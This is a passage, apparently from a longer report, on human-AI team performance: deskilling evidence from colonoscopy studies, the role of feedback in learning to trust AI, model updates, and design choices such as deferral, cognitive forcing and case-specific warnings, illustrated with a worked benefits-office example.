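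Rules that apply to everyone are harder to undo than a stop, so hurrying them is riskier. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, in which acting too early can entrench measures that don't work and waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed. Australia's response falls between the two. It ordered a review of the Medicare case in September 2026 and accepted all 18 recommendations in November. Infobae reported that immediate reporting would become mandatory, but according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026), the review only recommends that officials consider reporting requirements and creates no new duty. Meanwhile, a parliamentary committee questioned OpenAI in public, and a senator's request led to the release of the documents behind the timeline. Lawmakers would have had neither the testimony nor the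 documents if they had passed a law in the first week.

An organisation can make different decisions at different speeds. It can let a duty manager or an automatic limit stop an AI within minutes, since the office can switch it on again. Whether and how to restart it can be decided more slowly, after people have had a chance to object. Stopping the AI also does some harm. Claimants waiting for money may suffer more from a week without decisions than from a 3% error rate, so the office needs clerks who can take over urgent claims, or permission to make provisional payments.

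Delay can also protect people if the office builds it into the decisions themselves. Suppose a decision to end someone's benefit takes effect only after 14 days, during which the claimant can object and the office can withdraw it. The number of wrong decisions that do damage is then

decisions a day × share wrong × (days to detect, decide and act − days of notice)

or zero if the notice period is longer than the cycle. With the 20-day cycle, 360 wrong decisions take effect instead of 1,200, even if no claimant objects. If the office cuts its cycle to under two weeks, it can withdraw every one of them in time. The price is that it also pays for 14 more days in cases where ending the benefit was right. For new claims, a waiting period would hurt the people it is meant to protect, and it is no help at all with a trade or a copied file, where the damage is done at once.

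## Does joint performance grow or decay with time?

A human-AI team can improve over time while the people in it get worse at working alone. Clerks who have reviewed an AI's draft decisions on claims for two years may know which kinds of file it gets wrong, and so work with it better than they did at first. But they have had little practice at deciding a claim from the beginning, which they will need to do if the office switches off a faulty AI.

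Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied industrial process control, described this loss of practice in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate and leave the operator the rest, which is often the hardest part. The operator also has to take over when the automation fails, but seldom controls the process by hand any more and may not know what state it is in. A clerk who used to decide 2,000 claims a year might now decide only the 100 most difficult, while an AI handles the rest. She no longer gets the practice of deciding the other 1,900, which is partly how she learned to deal with difficult claims. Bainbridge added that the first people to supervise an automated plant do well because they once ran it by hand, an advantage their successors won't have.

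Mitchell and colleagues argue that the same applies to people who oversee AI agents. Someone who uses an agent for a task she is still learning may never acquire the skill to check its work. Even an experienced programmer is in that position when an agent writes code for her in a language she doesn't know.

### Learning when to trust the AI

The experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled in 2024 gave people little chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, recorded how the experiments in all 74 papers worked. Participants typically came for a single session and judged about 30 cases without practice. Only 10 of the 74 studies gave outcome feedback, telling people the correct answer after they decided.

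Thirty cases are too few to learn where an AI is weak, even with feedback. Suppose an AI is right on 40% of claims with foreign income and 95% of all others, and one claim in ten has foreign income. In 30 claims, a clerk sees about three with foreign income. The AI gets one or two of those wrong, and one or two of the other 27, so she has no reason yet to suspect that the AI is weak on foreign income.

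Researchers comparing two screen designs also have a reason to withhold feedback, because they don't want people to change during the test. But their results then describe people who are new to the AI.

Berger and colleagues compared the experiments with and without feedback. The figures are Hedges' g, and a positive one means synergy.

| Experiments | Effects | Team against the better of the two | 95% interval |
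|---|---|---|---|
| All, no feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| All, with feedback | 98 | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| AI explains itself, no feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| AI explains itself, with feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

When the AI explained its answers, teams with feedback outperformed teams without it by 0.60 standard deviations (interval 0 to 0.94). If clerks' scores have a standard deviation of 12 files in 100, that is about 7 more files right per 100. Across all the experiments, the difference was smaller and less certain, at 0.34 (−0.01 to 0.69). Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. Berger and colleagues infer that explanations help mainly when people can find out whether the AI is trustworthy. Without feedback, explanations give people more reasons to accept an answer, but people can't learn whether convincing explanations tend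 to accompany correct answers.

The result is promising, but the evidence is thin. Neither estimate with feedback is clearly above zero, so the analysis doesn't establish synergy. A single study of image classification contributed 48 of the effects with feedback, and the 24 effects with both feedback and explanations come from five publications at most. The counts also don't fully agree, as the paper's supplement lists 11 publications with feedback, and their effects add up to 137. No study assigned feedback at random, so experiments with feedback may have done better because of their tasks or participants. Berger and colleagues repeated the analysis with 12 other features of the experiments, one at a time, and the direction stayed the same. Any one of those features is therefore less likely to explain the difference, but several together still could.

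The averages may also understate what people learn, because they include cases from before people had learned anything. In three studies with records for each case, people increasingly sided with a more accurate AI if they had useful signals. Siding with the AI more often brings a weaker person's score closer to the AI's, but to beat the AI, that person would also have to learn which cases it gets wrong.

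Few of these experiments used generative AI. The researchers' announcement, *Human learning is an underestimated factor in the success of human–AI teams* (idw, 2026), lists it as an open question and suggests that chatbots could give people personalised feedback and explanations, provided someone finds out the right answer.

### Feedback at work

That condition is hard to meet in many jobs. Berger and colleagues note that people learn badly from late or unreliable feedback. A benefits clerk hears about a wrong refusal only if the claimant appeals, and hears nothing about a claim she wrongly granted. A colonoscopist gets a laboratory report on each growth she removes, but nobody tells her about the one she missed. The stock-ordering game was unusual in giving participants feedback after every order.

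Campagner and colleagues consider it fundamental that users learn to judge accurately when the system is right, and suggest using their formal conditions for synergy as training goals. An office could have a clerk practise on old files whose answers it knows until she overrules the AI rightly more often than wrongly. The training would help only to the extent that the old files resemble new ones.

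### Doctors after the software arrives

The best-known evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced detection software at the end of 2021. After that, the date of each colonoscopy determined whether doctors used the software. The researchers compared unassisted colonoscopies that the same 19 experienced doctors performed in the three months before the software was introduced and the three months after.

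| Colonoscopies | Number | Share with at least one adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Before the software arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, software off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, software on | 734 | 25.3% |

After doctors got the software, the share of patients in whom they found adenomas without using it fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). When they did use it, their detection rate was 2.9 points higher than on days without it, which looks like augmentation, but 3.1 points lower than before they had it. The 2.9-point and 3.1-point differences could both be due to chance, but they show how a team can seem to improve on a person only because the person has got worse. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that this may have inflated the gains in earlier randomised trials, if the doctors in those trials were already used to the software.

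The study was observational, and the mix of patients changed at the same time as the technology. Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. The total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. Patients in the later period were slightly younger, which should lower the detection rate, and more of them were men, which should raise it. The fall in the detection rate remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but other differences between the patients could still have affected it. Doctors may also have hurried because they were busier, and the researchers had no data on how long each examination took.

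Much of the fall came from the five women doctors in the group, whose rate dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%. The 14 men's rate went from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change that could be due to chance. If the women had kept their earlier rate, the overall fall would have been about 2 points. Budzyń and colleagues mention regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones, as a possible reason why the centres with the highest rates fell furthest. This could explain who fell most, but it could explain the fall in the average only if the whole group had an unusually good three months beforehand.

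Even if the software caused the fall, three months is a short time for doctors with an average of 28 years' experience to lose an ability. They may instead have looked less carefully. Rogelberg (2025) reports that Romańczyk, one of the researchers, was surprised by the result and thought over-reliance was part of the cause. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less when the software was on.

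A later trial in Norway found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the software, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. They measured the share of patients in whom a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

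| Doctors | Before | With the software | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the inexperienced doctors improved with the software. After it was removed, neither group differed significantly from its starting point. The experienced doctors' results are compatible with a fall to about 23%, a rise to about 31%, or anything in between, so a moderate loss remains possible. The inexperienced doctors' final phase came an average of 17 months after their first, and doctors in training would normally improve over that time. The trial had no comparison group that never had the software, so it can't show whether they learned more or less than they would have without it.

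Both studies may be right. Doctors in Poland were still using the software on other days, while doctors in Norway no longer had it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may disappear once doctors get used to working alone again. The Norwegian measure would also miss a loss that affected only small growths. In Poland, the number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy didn't change, though these were rare. The Polish result is more relevant to a hospital whose software fails for a day, because its doctors would have no time to readjust.

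Other evidence is mildly reassuring. Pedersen and colleagues describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which doctors' detection without the software held steady after its introduction, and those who already found many adenomas improved further. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on that study, calls the result a reassuring signal. However, doctors may also have improved for other reasons over the three years. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors who trained with the software later did better on quality measures than those who trained without it. They studied only six doctors, so one or two talented trainees could account for the difference.

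Losing unaided skill matters because the AI is not always available and people sometimes have to correct it. The team's accuracy also depends on the person's own judgement. In the model by Kong and colleagues, if the person's accuracy falls from 75% to 70%, the highest accuracy they can reach with no overlap and an AI that is 80% accurate drops from 86.0% to 83.9%.

### Learning a job with AI at hand

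In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin had 52 mostly junior programmers complete tasks with a software library that was new to them. Half, chosen at random, could use an AI assistant. That half scored 50% on a quiz taken afterwards without AI, while the other half scored 67%. The AI users were not significantly faster at the tasks either. Programmers who asked the AI to explain things learned more than those who had it write the code. But they chose how to use the AI, so the more curious ones might have learned more anyway.

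*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey, who practised mathematics with or without GPT-4 and then took an exam without it.

| Help during practice | Practice score against no AI | Exam score against no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GPT-4 chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT-4 set up to give hints | 127% higher | About the same |

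According to Hardman's *From AI Tutors to AI Study Mates*, the researchers explained that students had used the chatbot as a crutch. Hints prevented the harm, but even the students who more than doubled their practice scores learned no more than those without AI. A manager who assesses trainees by their work with AI could seriously misjudge what they can do without it.

AI can also teach. In *Coach not crutch*, Lira, Rogers and colleagues found that people who practised writing cover letters with an AI tool improved more than people who received feedback from human editors. People who only saw an AI-written letter did as well as those who practised with the tool. A good letter probably shows learners what to imitate next time, whereas the answer to one equation is little help in solving another. The effect of AI on trainees may therefore depend on whether its output shows them how to do the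 work, and whether they still have to do some of it themselves.

None of these experiments tests whether experts lose a skill they already have, and the tests came soon after the practice.

### When the AI changes

What people learn about an AI can go out of date with the next version. *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (Bansal et al., 2019) tested this with simple simulated systems and online workers. Teams performed worse with a more accurate version if it made mistakes on cases where people had learned to trust the old one.

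Suppose a clerk learns that her office's AI is poor at claims with foreign income. She decides those claims herself, getting 16 of 20 right, and accepts the AI's answer on all the others.

| Claims | Old AI right | New AI right | Team with old AI | Team with new AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 ordinary | 76 | 68 | 76 | 68 |
| 20 with foreign income | 4 | 18 | 16 | 16 |
| All 100 | 80 | 86 | 92 | 84 |

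The team gets 8 points worse even though the AI improves by 6 points, because the clerk keeps a habit that suited the old version. She could not tell from the new version's overall accuracy that the habit no longer works.

Bansal and colleagues proposed a compatibility score, the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. Here it can be at most 90%, because the new AI gets at most 72 of those 80 cases right. A developer can train a new version to avoid mistakes on cases the old one got right, but this usually lowers overall accuracy somewhat. *MUSCLE* (Echterhoff and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to language models and reduced these new mistakes by up to 40% in an update from one Llama model to the next. It compared the models' answers and did not test whether people worked better with them.

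Model updates make slow feedback less useful. If appeals take six months and the supplier replaces the model every three, a clerk always learns about a version the office no longer uses. She could develop good general habits, such as checking sums, but she is unlikely to learn reliably where the current version fails. An office can reduce the problem by running each new version on its old files and telling staff which kinds of claim it handles worse than the previous version did.

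### Years of working together

No published study appears to have measured people alone, AI alone and the two together in the same workplace over several years. None of the 370 effects that Berger and colleagues re-examined came from routine work, and only 38 came from experiments with more than one session. The average team performs worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone, and it is therefore unknown whether that gap shrinks after a thousand cases, or whether staff who have worked with a reliable AI for five years still notice its rare errors.

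Field data over longer periods don't settle this either. The radiologists came to reject fewer of an AI's findings, but nobody recorded what they would have concluded without it. There is also no long-term evidence on how quickly a lost skill returns, or on whether people who learned their profession with AI become experts who can supervise it. The programmers and students in the skill experiments would need to be several years into their careers before anyone could tell.

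Hospitals could collect some of this evidence without a new kind of trial. The Polish centres already switched their software on and off by date. If a hospital turned its software off on a few random days each month for ten years, it could compare its doctors' results with and without the software over time, including those of doctors who had never worked without it before. Patients seen on those days would lose whatever benefit the software brings, so the hospital would have to decide how many days without it the evidence justifies.

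## Which ways of dividing the work raise joint performance?

An office that introduces an AI this year can't wait ten years for such evidence before deciding which claims the AI handles, which go to clerks, and when clerks see the AI's answer. Teams that divide the work do better in the pooled results, but we can't tell from those results whether dividing it was the reason, so experiments that compare arrangements directly are a better guide.

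### Sending each case to whoever does it better

A deferral rule sends each case to the AI or to a person, depending on which is likely to do better. For example, if an AI gets 95% of ordinary claims right but only 60% of claims with foreign income, and clerks get 85% of the foreign-income claims right, the rule sends the foreign-income claims to the clerks.

| Claims | AI alone, right answers | Deferral, right answers |
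|---|---|---|
| 70 ordinary | 66.5 | 66.5 (AI decides) |
| 30 with foreign income | 18 | 25.5 (clerk decides) |
| All 100 | 84.5 | 92 |

Nobody has to weigh advice, and the clerks read 30 files instead of 100. The sorting in the Swedish mammography trial was a milder form of this division of work.

To learn the rule, the office needs past claims with known answers and a record of what the AI and the clerks each decided. It groups the claims by something it can observe before anyone decides, such as foreign income or the AI's confidence, and compares the AI's and the clerks' error rates within each group. A more elaborate method is to train a model to predict from the file whether the AI or the clerk will be right. Smaller differences in accuracy take more data to detect. For a gap of two standard errors, the office needs about 24 claims of one kind, decided by each side, to tell 85% accuracy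 from 60%, and about 460 to tell 85% from 80%.

The score of 92 also assumes that the office can tell the two kinds of claim apart. If the rule sends a fifth of each kind to the wrong place, and clerks would get 85% of ordinary claims right too, the score falls to 89.1. Foreign income is easy to sort by if the application form asks about it. The AI's confidence is riskier to sort by, because claims that the AI gets wrong with high confidence stay with the AI.

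No clerk sees those mistakes, which account for 3.5 of the 8 remaining errors in the example. The office can have clerks decide a random sample of the AI's claims from scratch, which would also show when a new version of the model has made the rule out of date. An automatic limit, like a circuit breaker, can deal with sudden faults.

### When to automate, assist or withhold advice

An office can also combine deferral with advice, by showing clerks the AI's answer on the cases they decide. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, developed a way to choose between these options and tested it on fact-checking. Their method needs one main measurement, V(x), which is how often people are right when they see that the AI puts the chance of a statement being true at x. If the AI decides alone and its probabilities are accurate, it is right with probability x or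 1 − x, whichever is larger. The rule is then

the AI decides if max(x, 1 − x) > V(x); otherwise a person decides

In July 2024, 1,501 people in the United States each judged whether 30 statements based on Wikipedia were true. They could search the web, but the AI, GPT-4o, could not. When the AI gave a statement a 50% probability of being true, people were right 62% of the time, so they improved on the AI. When it gave a probability of 81%, people were right about 79% of the time and would have done slightly better by following the AI. The estimated rule for dividing the work gave people the statements with probabilities between 33% and 69% and left the rest to the AI.

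The researchers then tested five arrangements on new participants. The times below are averages over all statements, including those that no person looked at.

| Who decides | Accuracy | People's time per statement |
|---|---|---|
| People, without the AI's figure | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
| People, with the AI's exact figure | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| People, with one of three figures (low, middle or high) | 72.5% | 45 seconds |
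| AI alone (calculated) | 73.3% | none |
| AI where it is confident, people without advice on the rest | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
| AI where it is confident, people with advice on the rest | 74.9% | 20 seconds |

Advice on every statement produced augmentation but not synergy. Deferral produced synergy and took less than half as much of people's time. Adding advice to deferral made no clear difference, because people decided only the statements on which the AI was unsure, and its advice on those contained little useful information. Where the law requires clerks to decide every case, the experiment suggests that they should see the AI's assessment, and that a rough signal may serve them as well as an exact percentage.

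Withholding advice makes sense if people stop making an effort once they see it. When the AI was certain that a statement was true, participants spent about 40% less time on it than when the AI gave it a 50% chance. The lost effort did little damage here, but it could do more among people who relax further, as the recruiters with the better AI did in Dell'Acqua's experiment. Another reason to withhold advice is that it may be weak, and in the model by Kong and colleagues weak advice can make people less accurate. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* adds that if the person and the AI share most of their evidence and the person ignores this overlap, the team never outperforms both partners, however capable the AI is. The office should then use whichever partner is more accurate.

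An AI can also choose case by case whether to give advice. *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (Noti and Chen, 2022) presents a system that advises users only when doing so is likely to improve their decisions. In a large experiment, people made better decisions with this system than with advice that was always present. Such a system has to predict the person's mistakes as well as its own, so it needs data on how people decide.

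Training the fact-checkers to trust the AI more would have done little to raise their accuracy. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting their overconfidence in their own judgement would have raised it by 1.7 points, while correcting their distrust of the AI would have added 0.1. For example, 29% of the statements they called definitely false were true. The radiologists' problem in the chest X-ray experiment was distrust of the AI. The researchers suggest that professionals may know their own abilities better than amateurs do but be more wary of outside advice.

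The method works best when the person and the AI have largely separate evidence, as the fact-checkers and GPT-4o did. If both look at the same image, as in the X-ray case, the AI's probability alone may not be enough to predict how well the person will do.

People have less to add when the AI is stronger. In the August 2026 version of their paper, Agarwal and colleagues recalculated the results for GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading OpenAI model that could search the web.

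| AI | AI alone | Advice on every statement | Deferral with advice | Share that people decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73.3% | 74.1% | 75.7% | 45.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86.4% | 83.0% | 86.7% | 13.9% |

The GPT-4o figures differ from the experiment's because they are predictions from a smaller sample of statements. People would need to decide about 20 statements for each extra right answer with GPT-4o, and roughly 35 with Sol. With Sol, constant advice would also produce worse results than letting Sol decide alone.

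This forecast involved no new participants, so it assumes that people respond to a given probability as they did in 2024. It may overstate people's contribution, because some of their advantage over GPT-4o probably came from searching the web, and Sol can run the same searches. The researchers also checked 20 of Sol's apparent errors and found that the official answer was wrong or ambiguous in 12. An office whose past rulings are similarly unreliable could send clerks many cases that the AI had decided correctly.

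### Making people think before they agree

Organisations can add steps that make it harder for people to accept AI advice without thinking. Researchers call these steps cognitive forcing. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces them to medicine and aviation, where they include checklists and a pause before a diagnosis.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three ways of dividing the work. Their 199 online participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a substitute for it. A simulated AI named the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation at once. Others answered first and could then revise, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or saw it only if they clicked a button.

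| Ingredient identified correctly | No AI | Suggestion and explanation at once | With a forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Questions the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

When the AI was wrong, forcing steps more than tripled the share of right answers, though people without any AI still did much better. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so people must have lost most of this gain on questions the AI got right. The averages imply that people answered about 72% of those questions correctly when they saw the AI's suggestion at once, and about 67% with a forcing step. If those rates held with an AI that was wrong only 5% of the time, forcing steps would lower overall accuracy from about 69% to 65%. This is a rough projection from averages, and people might treat a better AI differently, but it suggests saving forcing steps for cases where an error is likely or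 would do serious harm.

The three steps did not differ clearly from one another, so deciding before seeing the AI's advice had no proven advantage over a 30-second wait. Later trials with physicians did not show an advantage either. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians who answered first scored no higher than those who saw the AI's assessment first. The kidney specialists all answered first and still rejected much correct advice. Physicians may defend a diagnosis they have just written down, whether or not it is correct.

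Deciding first also takes the most labour, because a person has to work through every case in full and the AI saves none of that work. An office that mainly wants a record of unaided decisions can have people decide first on only a sample of cases.

People dislike being slowed down. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, the designs that people liked and trusted least gave the best results when the AI was wrong. The forcing steps helped people who enjoy mental effort more than they helped others. A clerk in a hurry can type any answer into the first box and then copy the AI's. Too much disruption can also overload people and lower their performance, according to the 2026 paper on execution plans.

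### Why explanations persuade more than they inform

An explanation can help a person tell good advice from bad only if she reads it critically each time, and many people don't. Buçinca and colleagues describe evidence that people take the presence of an explanation as a sign that the AI is competent, and then agree with the AI more often, whether it is right or wrong. The meal experiment had no group that saw suggestions without explanations, so we can't tell from its 8% figure how much of the over-reliance came from the explanations.

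More agreement with the AI can still raise performance. This would explain why AI explanations were associated with larger gains over people alone in the 2026 meta-analysis, even though they can fail to help people spot errors. Suppose a person is right on 60% of yes-or-no cases, an AI is right on 80%, and their errors are independent. In 100 cases, both are right on 48, only the AI is right on 32, and only the person is right on 12.

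| Share of disagreements in which the person follows the AI | AI's right answers she adopts | Her own right answers she keeps | Team total, with the 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, without explanations | 16 of 32 | 6 of 12 | 70 |
| 75%, with explanations | 24 of 32 | 3 of 12 | 75 |

The explanations make her no better at telling who is right, and she now gives up nine of her own right answers instead of six. She still gains five points because the AI is right more often than she is. If she were right on 80% of cases and the AI on 60%, the same increase in agreement would lower the team's score from 70 to 65. Vaccaro and colleagues report an association between explanations and augmentation, which more agreement with a stronger AI can produce. Always following the stronger AI would score 80, the same as the AI alone, so agreement alone can't produce synergy.

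The association may have other causes. A language model's explanation may contain a fact or reasoning step that the person lacked, whereas many earlier systems only listed which features had influenced a score. Outcome feedback and other differences between the experiments may also matter.

An office can make an AI's explanations more useful by requiring them to point to evidence that staff can check. A clerk may simply accept the statement "The claimant's income exceeds the limit", but a reference to the payslip on page 4 lets her verify it. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, describe explanations that change with the AI's confidence. When confidence is low, the system explains the alternatives as well as its preferred answer. This requires a trustworthy measure of confidence, which they note is harder to obtain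 from language models than from older prediction systems.

### Warnings tied to the case

A general reminder that AI makes mistakes doesn't help a doctor decide which recommendation to doubt. Qazi and colleagues tested a more specific warning in a randomised trial posted in June 2026. Seventy-two physicians assessed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had put serious errors into three of the six. FindATrial's *Behavioral nudges to reduce doctors' overreliance on AI diagnostic suggestions* lists at least 10 hours of training in language models as a condition for taking part.

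Half of the trial's design resembled that of the earlier trial with planted errors, but here a randomly chosen group of physicians also received two cues. The first was ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, meant to give them realistic expectations. The second was a rating of each recommendation, shown as a number and a traffic light. The researchers averaged ratings from three language models from different families to produce it. Reviewers scored the physicians' reasoning without knowing who had received the cues. Physicians with the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those without (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

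This is direct evidence that a case-specific warning can help, and the physician only has to glance at it. The wide interval leaves the size of the benefit uncertain. The physicians received both cues together, so it is unclear whether the traffic light would have worked alone. As in the earlier trial, half the recommendations contained planted errors, which enlarges the average effect. If the whole gain came from the three flawed cases, it was about 15 points on each. With errors in 5% of recommendations, the average gain would be about 0.8 points, or less if false alarms led physicians to reject good advice.

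A more serious concern is that the researchers planted the errors, so the three rating models had no particular reason to make the same mistakes. A real error by ChatGPT may come from a misleading source or a knowledge gap that the other models share. All three would then rate the wrong recommendation highly, and the physician would see a green light.

A green light on a wrong answer can be worse than no light because it reassures physicians. Suppose they catch 30% of errors with no light, 60% with a red light and 20% with a green one.

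| Share of errors that get a red light | Errors caught out of 50, with the light | Errors caught without it |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 28 | 15 |
| 40% | 18 | 15 |
| 20% | 14 | 15 |

With these invented rates, the light helps only if it turns red on more than a quarter of errors. A hospital can measure how often it does by testing the rating models on mistakes its AI actually made, rather than planted ones. The hospital could also show physicians when the models disagree. If two models rate a recommendation at 90% and a third at 30%, the average of 70% hides the low rating. Checks that don't rely on a language model, such as a database of drug interactions, are less likely to share the AI's errors.

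### A test an office can run

None of these designs is best for every office, but an office can compare them on its own files. It first takes a random sample of all old claims, not just those that were appealed, and has two senior clerks re-examine each one to establish the right answer. It then randomly assigns its other clerks to two groups. Clerks in one group decide the claims without AI, while those in the other record their own answer to each claim, then see the AI's answer and may change theirs. The AI also decides every claim alone.

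The kidney trial suggests that the second group's first answers can't replace the group without AI, but the office needs them to count how often clerks switch from wrong to right and from right to wrong. The office should also record the time taken and, before it sees the results, decide how much weight to give errors.

Suppose an office tests 1,000 claims. A clerk takes 12 minutes to decide a claim alone and 14 with the AI, and the office counts a wrong ruling as five hours of work. For simplicity, assume both groups' unaided answers are equally good.

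| Arrangement | Right on 700 ordinary claims | Right on 300 with foreign income | Right in total | Staff hours | Staff hours plus cost of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerks alone | 616 | 255 | 871 | 200 | 845 |
| AI alone | 665 | 180 | 845 | 0 | 775 |
| Clerks with AI | 651 | 234 | 885 | 233 | 808 |
| Deferral (calculated) | 665 | 255 | 920 | 60 | 460 |

The clerks with AI achieve synergy, with 885 right answers against 871 and 845. A manager who looked only at the totals might introduce advice for every claim. The record of switches shows why she shouldn't:

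| Claims | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Net effect of advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45 | 10 | +35 |
| With foreign income | 12 | 33 | −21 |

The AI's advice helps clerks on ordinary claims, but the AI does even better on those claims alone. On claims with foreign income, its advice makes clerks less accurate. The results therefore favour deferral, in which the AI decides ordinary claims and clerks decide the others without advice. Deferral makes 75 fewer errors than the AI alone and takes 60 hours of staff time, so it is worthwhile if avoiding an error is worth more than 48 minutes of work. If the law required a clerk to decide every claim, the best choice here would be to give advice only on ordinary claims, which produces 906 right answers.

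The split of 33 harmful switches to 12 helpful ones is unlikely to be due to chance. The office should still choose its types of claim beforehand, or some may stand out by luck. It should also count wrongful refusals separately. If these make up most of the AI's 35 errors on ordinary claims, the office could let the AI grant claims and have clerks decide the ones it would refuse.

The 920 is a calculation, because no group in the test worked under deferral, so the office would have to try deferral on new claims. Agarwal and colleagues tested their fact-checking rules this way, and their predictions came within 1.6 percentage points of the measured accuracy. But their participants worked for a single session. Clerks who decide only foreign-income claims for a year might get better at them or tire of them.
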